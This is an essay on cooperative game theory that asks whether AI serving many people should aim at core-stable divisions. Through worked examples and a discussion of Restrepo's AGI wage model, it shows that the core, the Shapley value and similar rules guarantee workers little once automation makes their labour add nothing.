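# Coalitional stability when human labour loses its value: what the core protects and whether AI should aim at it

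## What the core is and why it is proposed as a test for AI

The core is a concept from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together. A division of a joint product lies in the core when no group could do better by leaving with what it controls. Some researchers want artificial intelligence (AI) that serves many people to meet a test of this kind, since nobody would then have a reason to leave. Such a division protects a group because the others would lose its cooperation if they treated it badly and it left. With advanced AI, the others may lose nothing when people who live by work leave, which raises the question of whom a stable division would then protect.

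Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces the idea of the core to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 wrote of "final settlements" that no group of traders would want to undo. Donald Gillies rediscovered the concept and brought it into game theory in 1959.

### Coalitions, worth and blocking

A coalition is any group of people who could act together, from a single person to the grand coalition, which includes everyone. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the most that S can secure using only what its members control. A member's endowment is what they own and can take with them if they leave, such as labour, land or machines. The simplest version of the theory measures worth in something people can freely transfer to one another, like money.

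Take an owner of capital and two workers. The owner has a workshop but cannot run it alone. Each worker has a garden plot that provides a meagre living.

| Who acts together | Worth |
|---|---|
| The owner alone | 0 |
| One worker alone | 1 |
| Both workers, without the owner | 2 |
| The owner and one worker | 6 |
| All three | 10 |

Suppose the three work together and the owner takes 1, leaving 4.5 for each worker. The owner and one of the workers now hold 5.5, but they could make 6 without the other worker. They block the division, meaning that they can leave, split the extra 0.5 and both be better off. The core is the set of divisions of the total that no coalition blocks, so every coalition receives at least its worth. An equal three-way split is in the core because any two people then hold about 6.67, and no two can make more than 6.

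Serrano notes that the standard model assumes the people left behind cannot stop a departing coalition from achieving its worth. If the owner could fence off the gardens, a worker's worth alone would drop from 1 to 0. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) covers such threats with a variant called the α-core, under which a coalition's worth is only what it can guarantee its members. Fewer coalitions can then block a division, so more divisions pass, and the α-core is the largest version of the core.

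### The least and the most that anyone can get

A worker who leaves the workshop can fall back on the garden. The garden is the worker's outside option, meaning what a person or group can get without the others. Since this option is worth 1, a worker offered less would leave.

The ceiling comes from everybody else's freedom to leave. A person's marginal contribution is what everyone together would lose if that person left: v(N) − v(N without i), where N is everyone and i is the person. Nobody in the core receives more than this. The proof takes one line: the others must receive at least v(N without i), the whole is v(N), and so i can have at most the difference. Writing x(i) for what person i receives, the two bounds are

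v(i) ≤ x(i) ≤ v(N) − v(N without i).

The same argument works with any group in place of i.

In the workshop, each worker therefore gets at least 1 and at most 10 − 6 = 4. The owner gets at most 10 − 2 = 8. The owner's outside option is 0, but the owner gets at least 2 in the core because the workers can take no more than 4 each. Any split that gives each worker between 1 and 4 and the owner the rest is stable, meaning that no coalition can do better alone.

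Together, the two workers contribute the full 10, since the owner makes nothing without them. Yet in the core they never get more than 8, because the owner can always carry on with one of them. If the workers could bind themselves to stay or leave together, the owner would lose that option, and the most the pair could get in the core would rise to 10. What the core guarantees therefore depends on which coalitions can form, as well as on what people own.

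Some situations have no stable division. In Serrano's example, three people share one unit by majority vote, so any two of them can take everything. A stable division would therefore have to give each pair at least 1, and the three pairs' shares would sum to at least 3. But each person belongs to two pairs, so those shares sum to only 2. An AI instructed to find a division in the core could not do so. Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently proved that, in games with transferable money, a stable division exists exactly when people could not produce more by dividing their time among smaller coalitions than by all working together. The workshop meets this condition. If each person split their time equally between the two pairs open to them, for instance, the pairs would produce half of 6 + 6 + 2, or 7, compared with 10 for all three working together.

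As a trading economy grows by adding copies of the same traders, its core shrinks to the outcomes of a competitive market. Edgeworth found this, and Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved it more generally in 1963. In a large economy, a stable division therefore gives people roughly what their endowments are worth at market prices.

### Stability is not fairness

The definition of the core does not require a division to be fair. A textbook chapter, *The Core*, illustrates this with three adventurers who share 1,000 gold coins. Ren and Azel could have secured 900 without Quinn, Azel and Quinn 600 without Ren, and Ren and Quinn 400 without Azel. The usual standard of fairness in this field is the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds to the group over every order in which the group might assemble. It gives Quinn 200 and leaves Ren and Azel 800 between them. But Quinn adds only 100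 to the 900 they could secure as a pair, so the fair division is unstable because Ren and Azel would do better to leave.

A division can also lie in the core and still seem unfair. In the workshop, the Shapley value gives each worker about 2.83 and the owner about 4.33, which happens to lie in the core. A division that gives each worker 1 and the owner 8 is also in the core, so someone who finds it outrageous can't use the core to explain why.

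Serrano gives a starker example, a parliament of 100 seats that decides by simple majority. One party holds 90 seats and five small parties hold 2 each. The only division of power in the core gives the large party everything. Each small party is a null player, meaning it adds nothing to any coalition, and the small parties have no way to block this division. The Shapley value also gives them nothing, so the harsh result comes from dividing power according to what each party adds, not from anything peculiar to the core.

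Serrano treats the core mainly as a prediction of where things will settle when people can freely form groups, and the Shapley value as the better example of a recommendation. Anyone who wants an AI to aim at the core therefore needs a further reason to treat that prediction as a goal.

### Why it appeals as a goal for AI

The case for using the core as a test for AI starts from disagreement among the people whose judgments are used to train it. Developers commonly adjust language models by asking people to compare pairs of answers and training the model on the results. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when those people hold conflicting values. In an idealised setting, the standard method ranks answers as a Borda count would, by how often people prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. A Borda count is a voting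 rule, so the method settles conflicts of value in a particular way, whether or not anybody intended it. It also ignores what a dissatisfied group could do instead.

A test based on the core needs no agreed theory of the good. It compares what people get with what those same people could get elsewhere, and never weighs one person's gain against another's loss. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters in federated learning, where several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Its example, with round numbers added here for illustration, has three participants, the third with very poor data. One model gives the first two an error of 1 each and the third an error of 1,000. Another gives the first two an error of 10 each and the third an error of 900. A rule that minimised either average error or the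 error of the worst-off participant would choose the second model. The core test rejects it because the first two could cut their error tenfold by training together.

This seems sensible for noisy data, but less so if the third participant is a person in real trouble. The feature that stops one member's bad data from harming everyone else also gives no weight to need.

The second attraction of the core is that it could reduce conflict between AI systems. If a system's treatment of everyone lay in the core, groups would have one less motive to build a rival. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider a group that believes an AI system serves it badly and decides to pool its resources and build its own. They suggest using cooperative game theory to study such decisions. They write that splitting up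 can be sensible, just as diners who disagree may go to different restaurants. But rival AI systems with different goals might come into conflict, and a national government may have no way to adopt two systems without dividing the country. Conitzer and colleagues would rather avoid competing AIs, or at least design them to make conflict less likely.

That motive matters only in groups that have the means to act on it. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) states for federated learning that if a group of participants can use their own resources to train a model they all prefer, they will stop contributing data and compute (the chips, data centres and energy that run AI systems). People with neither data nor compute to withhold cannot make that threat.

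### How far anyone has proposed it

The proposal to use the core as a test for AI has not been developed very far. Conitzer and colleagues discuss it in a few paragraphs of a general case for using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues has sections on voting rules, near-duplicate answers, lost welfare and training by pairwise contests, but none on the core. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from a British public research funder, offered £3.4 million for work on governing AI. Its topics of interest included "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders with irreconcilable goals, which is a broader subject than the core. Bargaining requires everyone to agree, so it doesn't test whether a smaller group could do better by itself. *Modeling evidential cooperation in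 large worlds* includes a proof that a standard bargaining solution can fall outside the core even when the core is not empty.

The formal proposals concern small collective decisions. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues give a training procedure that finds a stable shared model when the participants' loss functions are convex, and an approximately stable one for smooth neural networks. Berker and colleagues study committees chosen by approval voting, where a committee is stable if no group of voters all prefer an alternative that fits within their proportional share of the seats. With six voters and three seats, for example, four voters are entitled to two seats. As of December 2025, it was not known whether a stable committee always exists. Berker and colleagues showed by computer search that one does whenever there are at most seven candidates, and concurrent work by Dominik Peters extended this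 to fifteen.

Other work applies the test to text. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) uses it for short slates of AI-written statements meant to represent a group's opinions, and includes a proof that one variant of the core can be empty. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) have a language model write a statement piece by piece so that the resulting lottery over statements is stable. They checked this with simulated people on a toy tree with three options at each of four steps, or 81 possible statements. No coalition could block their method at any level of polarisation they tried, while coalitions could block both a random choice and the choice with the highest total utility. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) considers agents who must share one policy and defines a core over their say in the decision.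 *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses a concept related to the core to pay creators whose work feeds an AI's output. None of these applications involves a general-purpose AI that divides the product of an economy.

The proposals for shared models, committees and consensus statements also differ from the workshop in what a departing group takes with it, which matters directly to people who live by work. In the proposals, the group takes a share of the decision in proportion to its numbers, as in what Blair and Larson call the ex-ante core, so a worker counts for as much as an owner. In the workshop, the group takes only what its members own and can do. Each worker's range of 1 to 4 depends on the garden plot and on how much the workshop would lose without that worker.

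## What the core guarantees once labour adds nothing

In the workshop, each worker can count on 1, the yield of a garden plot, and can get at most 4, the amount the others would lose if that worker left. If the owner installs an AI system that makes 100 without any help, a worker can still tend a garden, and so adds 1 to any coalition, the same amount the worker would make alone. The owner and one worker together make 101, and all three make 102.

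The least and the most that each person can get in the core are now equal. A worker cannot get less than 1, because the garden yields that much, or more than 102 − 101 = 1. The owner cannot get less than 100 or more than 102 − 2 = 100. The core therefore contains a single division, (100, 1, 1), with 100 for the owner and 1 for each worker. A worker who used to get 4 now gets 1, although output has grown tenfold.

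Then the gardens fail too, perhaps because the data centre takes the water. The total is now 100. A worker makes 0 alone and adds 0 to any coalition, so the only division in the core is (100, 0, 0). If the workers had sold their gardens beforehand, the money would count as part of their endowment, and the core would still guarantee them more than zero.

Once labour adds nothing, an AI that used the core as a strict test would have to reject (98, 1, 1), because the owner could block it by making 100 alone. An owner who wanted to feed the workers wouldn't object, but that owner's payoff should then include the satisfaction of feeding them, which a worth measured in money leaves out.

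### Losing the ceiling and losing the floor

The workers have lost two things for two different reasons. The ceiling falls when other people stop needing someone. The floor falls when that person can no longer live without the others. Either can happen alone, as the range of payoffs for one worker shows:

| | Gardens yield 1 each | Gardens yield nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The workshop needs workers | 1 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
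| AI runs the workshop | exactly 1 | exactly 0 |

The top right cell describes people who live entirely by work, before AI arrives. The workshop makes nothing without them, yet the core guarantees them nothing. A division of (10, 0, 0) is stable because two workers with no gardens and no workshop can't do better by leaving. So for people with no outside option, AI removes the chance of getting more than the minimum of zero, but it doesn't remove a guarantee, because they never had one.

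A worker's ceiling is what everyone can make together minus what the others can make without that worker, so more output does not by itself lower it. Suppose a different AI let all three people make 100 together, but let the owner and one worker make only 80. Each worker could then get up to 20, five times as much as before.

### What a union can still claim

Workers have long bargained together when each had little power alone. Before AI, a union of both workers could get anything from 2, the yield of their gardens, to the full 10.

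With AI in the workshop, the owner loses nothing if the union leaves. In the core, the union gets exactly 2, because it adds only 102 − 100 = 2 to the total and its members can make 2 from their gardens without the owner. Once the gardens fail, it gets 0. Acting together does not restore the higher maximum workers had before AI, because the union adds only the sum of what its members could make alone.

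A strike has force only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers. *Capitalist-Worker Conflict and Involuntary Unemployment* (Osborne) models a capitalist who first chooses how many workers to hire and then bargains with them over the wage. Hiring everyone available would leave nobody to break a strike and so weaken the capitalist's position, so the capitalist leaves some workers unemployed. In the same model, higher unemployment benefits make strike-breakers more expensive, which changes the bargaining power of both sides. An AI that can run the workshop could also replace strikers, but its cost would not depend on benefits. Benefits would then still raise the minimum a worker receives, but they would no longer make a strike more effective.

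### Other ways to divide the total

Perhaps the problem is specific to the core, and another rule would give the workers more. The obvious candidate is the Shapley value, which pays each person their average marginal contribution.

The three people can arrive in six orders. Before AI, a given worker adds 1 in each of the two orders where they come first, 6 when they come second after the owner, 1 when they come second after the other worker, and 4 in each of the two orders where they come last. The average is (2 + 6 + 1 + 8) / 6, or about 2.83. With AI in the workshop, the worker adds 1 in every order, so the average is 1, or 0 without gardens.

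That last result follows from one of the conditions that define the Shapley value. Serrano lists four: the rule hands out the whole total, treats interchangeable people equally, gives each person in a combined game the sum of what they would get in the separate games, and gives nothing to a null player. Only the Shapley value meets all four. Equal division, which would give each person a third of the 100, meets the first three, so only the null-player condition rules it out here.

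That condition is hard to drop because other conditions imply it. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value is also the only rule that hands out the whole total, treats interchangeable people equally and makes a person's pay depend only on their marginal contributions. In a game where nobody can produce anything, the total is 0 and equal treatment gives everyone 0. A null player in any other game also has marginal contributions of zero, so they must get 0 too. To give the workers more, a rule has to pay people for something other than what they add.

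While the gardens still yield something, the workers are not quite null players. In *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) use the term "dummy" for someone who adds exactly their stand-alone worth to every coalition. They call becoming a dummy "dummification" and describe it as a complete loss of synergy. Under their definition, coalitions without that person keep their old worth, but in the workshop the AI also raises what the owner can make alone from 0 to 100.

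The nucleolus is another rule that picks a single division. It seems more promising at first because it gives priority to the worst-treated coalition. For each coalition, the rule subtracts what the members could secure by themselves from what they receive. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest difference as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, compare it to the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off, applied to coalitions instead of people.

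Before AI, the nucleolus gives each worker 2.5, which is 1.5 more than the garden yields. The owner and either worker together get 7.5, which is also 1.5 more than the 6 they could make as a pair. Paying one worker more would reduce the margin for the owner and the other worker, and paying that worker less would reduce the worker's own margin.

But the nucleolus always lies in the core when the core isn't empty. In a core division, every coalition receives at least its worth, so none of the differences is negative. The nucleolus makes the smallest difference as large as possible, so none of its differences can be negative if a core division exists. When the core is the single division (100, 0, 0), the nucleolus is that division. The workers are badly off, but by this measure they aren't treated badly, because they receive exactly what they could get alone.

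Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, starts from what each person would have if talks broke down. It then chooses the division that maximises the product of everyone's gains over that starting point. With freely transferable money, this means an equal split of the surplus. Before AI, the three would have 0, 1 and 1 without a deal and 10 with one. They split the surplus of 8 equally, and each worker ends up with about 3.67. With AI, they would have 100, 1 and 1 without a deal and 102 with one, which leaves no surplus to split. The same is true after the gardens fail. (Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities with nothing subtracted, is a different quantity and does not have this problem.)

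For one worker, the results are:

| | Before AI | AI runs the workshop | The gardens fail as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 to 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2.83 | 1 | 0 |
| Nucleolus | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining | 3.67 | 1 | 0 |

These rules disagree about how to share the gains from working together. With no such gains, they have nothing to disagree about.

### A landowner and landless peasants

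The workshop goes straight from full dependence on workers to none. An older model lets us follow the change gradually. *Ownership and the Production Function* (Shapley and Shubik, 1967) analyses a simple model of farm output under several systems of ownership: a feudal estate, a capitalist with landless peasants, a society of small landowners, a village commune and a corporation. Shapley also set out the landless and smallholder cases in a shorter paper that year.

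In the landless case, as Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it, one player owns a cornfield and the rest are peasants with no land. The crop depends on how many of them work. A coalition that includes the landlord is worth the crop its peasants can grow, and a coalition without the landlord is worth 0. If f(k) is the crop with k peasants and there are n players in all, the landlord's Shapley value is

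[f(0) + f(1) + ... + f(n − 1)] / n.

The landlord is equally likely to arrive at any place in the order, and on arrival adds the crop that the peasants already present can grow. The peasants share the rest equally.

Suppose there are four peasants, and the crop is worth 0, 50, 80, 95 or 100 when zero, one, two, three or four of them work. The landlord's Shapley value is 325 / 5 = 65, which leaves 8.75 for each peasant. In the core, no peasant can get more than 5, because losing any one of them reduces the crop's value by only 5. The landlord therefore gets between 80 and 100. The Shapley value lies outside the core because it gives the landlord and any three peasants a total of 91.25, but they could make 95 without the fourth and divide it so that each of them is better off.

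Shapley compares his value with the competitive wage, which equals what the last labourer adds. In this example the wage is also 5, the most a peasant can get in the core, so a competitive labour market would give these peasants the best terms that stability allows.

Suppose the landlord now has a machine that does the work of one or more labourers, and the field can use no more than four labourers' work.

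| Labourers the machine replaces | Most one peasant can get in the core | Shapley value of one peasant | Most a union of all four can get in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.75 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.75 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most a single peasant can claim drops to zero as soon as the machine can replace one labourer, because the landlord then has five workers for four jobs, counting the machine. But if all the peasants refuse to work, the machine grows only 50, so a union could claim up to the 50 that would be lost. Organising therefore helps a great deal while workers are individually replaceable but the machine can't yet replace them all. The amount a union can claim shrinks with every job the machine takes over, and reaches zero once the machine can do them all.

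### Who owns the field

Results for the same field differ greatly depending on who owns it. The table compares the systems that Shapley and Shubik considered, except the corporation. The simplified rules and the same round numbers are added here for illustration. A feudal lord commands the peasants' labour as well as the land. Smallholders each own a quarter of the field. In a commune, the result depends on how many villagers must agree before anyone can use the field. Under automation, a machine does all the work and belongs to whoever owns the land.

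| Who controls the field | Core share of one peasant | Shapley value of one peasant | Core share after automation | Shapley value after automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal lord | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capitalist with landless peasants | 0 to 5 | 8.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Four smallholders | 13.75 to 28.75 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Commune, any three can use the field | no stable division | 25 | no stable division | 25 |
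| Commune, all four must agree | 0 to 100 | 25 | 0 to 100 | 25 |

The lord or the capitalist receives whatever the peasants do not. Before automation, the lord gets 100 under both the core and the Shapley value, while the capitalist gets 80 to 100 in the core and 65 under the Shapley value. After automation, the lord and the capitalist each get 100.

Under these rules, the automated capitalist farm and the feudal estate are the same game, because every coalition that includes the owner is worth 100 and every other coalition is worth 0. The capitalist's peasants, unlike the lord's, may withdraw their labour, but doing so doesn't change the crop. Real lords had to worry about serfs who ran away or worked slowly, so in that respect the machine's owner is in a stronger position.

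Automation removes the uncertainty about what each smallholder gets but leaves the average at 25. Before the machine, three of them could grow 71.25 on their three quarters of the land, so the fourth could get no more than 28.75. Afterwards, each quarter yields 25 whoever works it, so each smallholder gets exactly 25. Their labour is now as useless as anyone else's, but they keep a share of the output because they own land that a machine can work.

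Under the commune's common ownership, what the core guarantees depends on how many villagers must agree before the field can be used. If any three villagers can use the whole field without the fourth, each group of three can block any division that gives it less than 95, and no division satisfies all four such groups. If everyone must agree, no smaller group can block anything, and even a division that gives one villager the whole crop is stable. The Shapley value gives each villager 25 in both cases, because the villagers are interchangeable.

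Shapley also gives a formula for smallholders with unequal amounts of land and labour. When each person is small compared with the whole, the Shapley value of person i is approximately

[A × (i's share of the land) + (1 − A) × (i's share of the labour)] × total output.

Here A is the average crop as labour rises from none to the full amount, divided by the crop with full labour. A is close to 1 when a little labour produces nearly the full crop, and close to 0 when the crop depends on almost everyone working. Labour therefore gets a 1 − A share of the crop. With A at 0.7, a landless worker who supplies a tenth of the labour gets 3% of the crop. With A at 0.99, the same worker gets 0.1%.

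Workers' share of output can fall without their income falling. If AI added 1,000 to output at every level of human labour, workers would receive a smaller share of a larger total, and their income would stay the same. They lose income when AI narrows the gap between what the economy produces with their labour and without it. At A = 1 there is no gap, and the formula divides all output according to land.

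The proportional Shapley value, a variant proposed by Béal and colleagues, already does this before any machine is introduced. It divides each coalition's gains in proportion to what its members could make alone. In a farming economy where everyone supplies equal labour, it shares the crop in proportion to landholdings. It requires everyone's stand-alone worth to have the same sign, so it is undefined for a group of landowners and landless peasants.

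### The glove market

The glove market, which Shapley also analyses, is the simplest case in which one side takes everything, and it involves no production. Some people own one right glove each, and others own one left glove each. A pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless, so a coalition is worth as many dollars as it has pairs.

Two people each have a right glove, a third has a left glove, and a pair is worth a dollar. The third person can make a pair with either of the other two, so neither of those two adds anything to what the whole group can earn. In the core, the owner of the left glove gets the full dollar and the owners of the right gloves get nothing. The Shapley value is less extreme, giving about $0.67 to the owner of the left glove and $0.17 to each of the others.

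The same thing happens in larger markets, even when the imbalance is small. With eight right gloves and seven left ones, the core gives each left glove $1 and each right glove nothing. The Shapley value gives them about $0.61 and $0.34 respectively. With seven of each, any price for a right glove from $0 to $1 is stable, but one extra right glove forces that price to zero. As the number of traders grows, the Shapley value also moves towards giving everything to the scarcer side, unless the two sides are nearly equal in size.

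Shapley notes in a footnote that the owners of the more plentiful glove can make it scarce. If there are eight right gloves and seven left ones, the right-glove owners can choose two of their number to withdraw, with or without compensation, which leaves six right gloves for seven left ones. The market then makes six pairs instead of seven, which wastes a dollar, but Shapley considers the threat credible enough that it might well raise the price of right gloves.

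Workers who compete with one another for too few jobs are in this position, and a union can help them in the same way that the two withdrawals help the owners of right gloves. But if every owner of a left glove had a machine that knits right gloves for free, each could make a pair alone, and the owners of right gloves would add nothing even if they all withdrew together. In the market of eight and seven, the Shapley value of a right glove would fall from 0.34 to 0, and the remedy in Shapley's footnote would no longer work.

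### What is proved and what is assumed

The floor and the ceiling follow from the definition of the core, so they hold for groups as well as individuals, whatever AI turns out to do. If a group can make nothing alone, and everyone else can make just as much without it, that group gets nothing in every core allocation, so neither an AI nor anyone else can give it more by choosing among them.

The numbers that go into v, however, could be wrong. Whether the owner can make 100 alone depends on technology and markets. Workers might still save the owner some compute, or several owners might compete for them, and either could leave workers with more than their gardens yield.

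Even when the technology is known, v depends on what each side can do to the other. Shapley defines v(S) as what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the others do, and warns that this can be misleading when a threat would also hurt the people who make it. A group that could wreck the workshop while harming itself may be worth more than its output suggests. A group with votes may be too. Osborne's *Why Do Some Goods Bear Higher Taxes than Others?* (1984) models taxes as a compromise under the threat of taxation by a majority, and finds a higher rate on land, which owners can't withhold, than on labour, which workers can.

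The numbers also depend on which claims other people will honour. Iñarra and colleagues discuss a problem from the Talmud in which two men hold a garment, one claiming all of it and the other half. The man who claims half concedes the other half, and they split the contested half equally, so he gets a quarter and the other man gets three quarters. This division is the nucleolus of a game in which a coalition is worth whatever remains after everyone outside it has received their full claim. Neither man has produced anything, and the man with the smaller claim is worth 0 alone. He still gets a quarter because the other man can't have the whole garment without his agreement.

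The same method would work in the automated workshop. Suppose the gardens are gone, but a court would enforce each worker's right to 10 of the 100 that the AI makes, whether the worker stays or leaves. The owner alone is then worth 80, each worker is worth 10, and the core is (80, 10, 10). The technology is the same as in the case where the workers got nothing. The workers' right to 10 is an assumption, but so was the owner's title to the machine, which made the owner worth 100 in the original case.

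## The view that markets and the option to separate still protect people

The AI in the workshop makes 100 whether or not anybody helps it. Some economists object that the AI uses compute that could have gone to another job, so a worker who does part of the work frees some of that compute and still adds to total output. On this view, people keep a wage even after full automation, and if employers offer too little, workers can leave and produce for one another.

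### What a worker is worth in compute

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, has developed this argument in the most detail. His 2025 paper, *We Won't be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. Whether it is worthwhile to do the work that way depends on how much compute it takes. He also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit.

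Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can keep growing only if the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both stay limited. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. For supplementary work, he suggests crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

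He proves that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. If an essential task were done only by people, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, and more of it would become valuable enough that someone would spend compute on it. People may keep doing the same work alongside the machines, but nobody depends on them for it.

An invented example shows what happens to wages. An economy needs calculating and nursing, and its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. There are four people, each able to do one unit of either task. One unit of compute can do one person's calculating, and once AGI arrives, four units can do one person's nursing. Competing employers pay each worker what a little more of that person's work would add to output.

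| | Output | Wage of each worker | Workers' share of output | Output if all four left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 units of compute, which can only calculate | 20 | 2.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 units, which can do both | 29 | 1 | 14% | 25 |
| 1,000 units, which can do both | 254 | 1 | 1.6% | 250 |

While computers can only calculate, people do all the nursing, and more computers make each nurse more valuable. Once compute can do both jobs, a nurse is worth the four units of compute that the nurse sets free. Each unit adds 0.25 to output wherever it goes, so the nurse earns 1. Output is now

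0.25 × (units of compute + 4 × number of workers).

Output now depends on the sum of labour and compute rather than their product, so ten times as much compute leaves the wage unchanged. Restrepo derives this additive form for any economy in which doubling all labour and compute doubles output. Each worker counts as the amount of compute needed to do the most demanding task that worker can do.

Supplementary work that stays with people adds a separate term to the formula, but the limit still applies. If a wage rose above the value of the compute that could replace the worker, employers would automate the job. According to Restrepo, such jobs stay human because so many people are available to do them that the pay is too low to justify using compute.

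Labour's share of output tends to zero because compute keeps growing and the workforce doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's compute could one day reach 10^54. Eight billion brains perform at most 8 × 10^27, so labour's share would be below one part in 10^26.

That figure describes a very distant limit. Restrepo puts today's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, so by the same measure the world's brains still have at least 80,000 times as much computing power. But replacing a worker may take less computing than a whole brain performs. A pocket calculator does an accountant's sums with a tiny fraction of the computing the accountant's brain uses, and if programs for other jobs need similarly little, labour's share will fall much sooner.

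### Better off than when?

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it, where "before" means an economy with no computers at all (the first row of the table). The wage of 1 after AGI is twice what people earned in that economy, but only 40% of the 2.5 they earned when computers could calculate but not nurse, a stage that looks more like the present.

In *Discussion*, their conference response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept that going from no automation to full automation would raise wages in the model, but they consider a gain "much less assured" when starting from today's partial automation. They cite earlier work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, which found that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert part of a job.

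The path of wages also depends on whether compute or knowledge holds automation back. If people had always known how to make computers nurse and had lacked only the compute, the wage in the example would rise from 0.5 to 1 as compute grew to 16 units, and stay there. It reaches 2.5, and then drops, only if compute accumulates before the knowledge arrives. Restrepo describes both cases and expects that the real path could mix them. When knowledge is the constraint, automating the last task that a group of workers had to themselves always cuts their pay, because they have nowhere else to move.

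Thompson and colleagues raise a different doubt about timing. People may keep doing a job for years after AI becomes able to do it, because the AI costs more. The paper cites a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already handle, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades in many of them, even if the cost of automating halved every year. The estimate covers only one technology, and automation spreads only if the cost of AI keeps falling, but the estimate is a reason not to read Restrepo's end state as a forecast for the next few years.

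### One owner, two owners and a cartel

Suppose each worker in the workshop now saves the owner compute worth 3. The owner still makes 100 alone, but makes 103 with one worker and 106 with both. The workers can still go back to their gardens and make 1 each.

In the core, a worker gets at least 1 and at most 106 − 103 = 3. Any wage in that range is stable, including a wage of 1, which leaves the owner with 104. Restrepo's workers receive the full value of the compute they save because he assumes competitive markets, but the core alone doesn't guarantee this when there is only one owner.

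Now divide the same compute between two rivals, A and B, who own 50 each. Either could employ both workers and make 56. A stable division must therefore satisfy

- A's income + both workers' income ≥ 56
- B's income ≥ 50.

The left-hand sides add up to everyone's income, and the right-hand sides add up to 106, the total available. So neither left-hand side can exceed its minimum, and B gets exactly 50. The same argument with the names swapped shows that A also gets exactly 50. That leaves 6 for the two workers, and since neither can get more than 3, each gets exactly 3.

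The workers' skills and the AI are the same in both cases. With two owners, a worker who gets less than 3 can join the other owner in a coalition that blocks the division. This requires each owner to have room for both workers. If each had only one vacancy, the stable wage would again be anything from 1 to 3, and a third worker competing for the two jobs would lower it to 1. Vacancies do not limit workers in Restrepo's economy, because workers can replace compute wherever it does their kind of work.

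A cartel undoes the protection. If A and B can bind themselves to act only together, no worker can leave with one of them, and wages can again fall anywhere from 1 to 3. A promise between them might not hold. Suppose each employs one worker at a wage of 1 and keeps 52. If A then offers both workers 1.5, A makes 56, pays out 3 and keeps 53. A merger removes that temptation because A and B then act as one. An AI that used the core as its test would not object to the lower wage after the merger, because the division (104, 1, 1) would then be stable.

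Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, point out that the average wage equals labour's share of output times output per hour, so automation that cuts the share can still raise the wage if output per hour rises enough. They estimate that a further fall in labour's share would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth in the United States from 1954 to 2019.

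Those estimates assume competition. When firms use market power to push down labour's share, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall. Their results also do not extend to full automation. In their model, with a fixed amount of capital per worker, the wage goes to zero when labour's share does.

Competition makes employers pay workers what they are worth to someone with compute, but it can't stop that amount from shrinking. If better software meant that a worker saved compute worth only 0.5, two rival employers would bid no more than 0.5, and the workers would go back to their gardens.

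### Leaving together

The gardens are then the last protection, and Restrepo's proof that wages can't fall below their old level applies the same idea on a large scale. He imagines a small cross-section of the workforce moving to a "no-AGI zone" and producing as people did before. The zone's output equals what those workers used to earn, while the rest of the economy loses output equal to what they earn now. If they used to earn more, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximise total output, so the workers must already be earning at least their old wage, without anyone having to leave.

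The same reasoning shows why a competitive market outcome lies in the core. Suppose some group could make more by itself than the market pays its members. A firm could hire the same people, rent the same tools, pay everyone a little more and keep a profit. In a competitive market a firm would already have done so, so every group receives at least its worth.

This guarantee is real, and it is attractive because it doesn't rely on anybody's generosity. But it covers only what a group could make with things its members own. In the nursing example, four people who leave with nothing but their labour make 2. The AGI economy pays them 4, so they stay. Their earlier income of 10 is not protected, because they earned it by working with 100 units of somebody else's compute. Restrepo's zone also needs a cross-section of workers, so even a thousand translators could not form one by themselves.

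If the four owned 36 of those 100 units, they could make 12 on their own, even with the old software. The AGI economy would have to pay them at least that much to stay, and it would pay them 13, of which 9 would be rent on their compute. How well the option to separate protects people therefore depends heavily on what they could take with them, which for most people would be some mixture of land, energy, tools and software.

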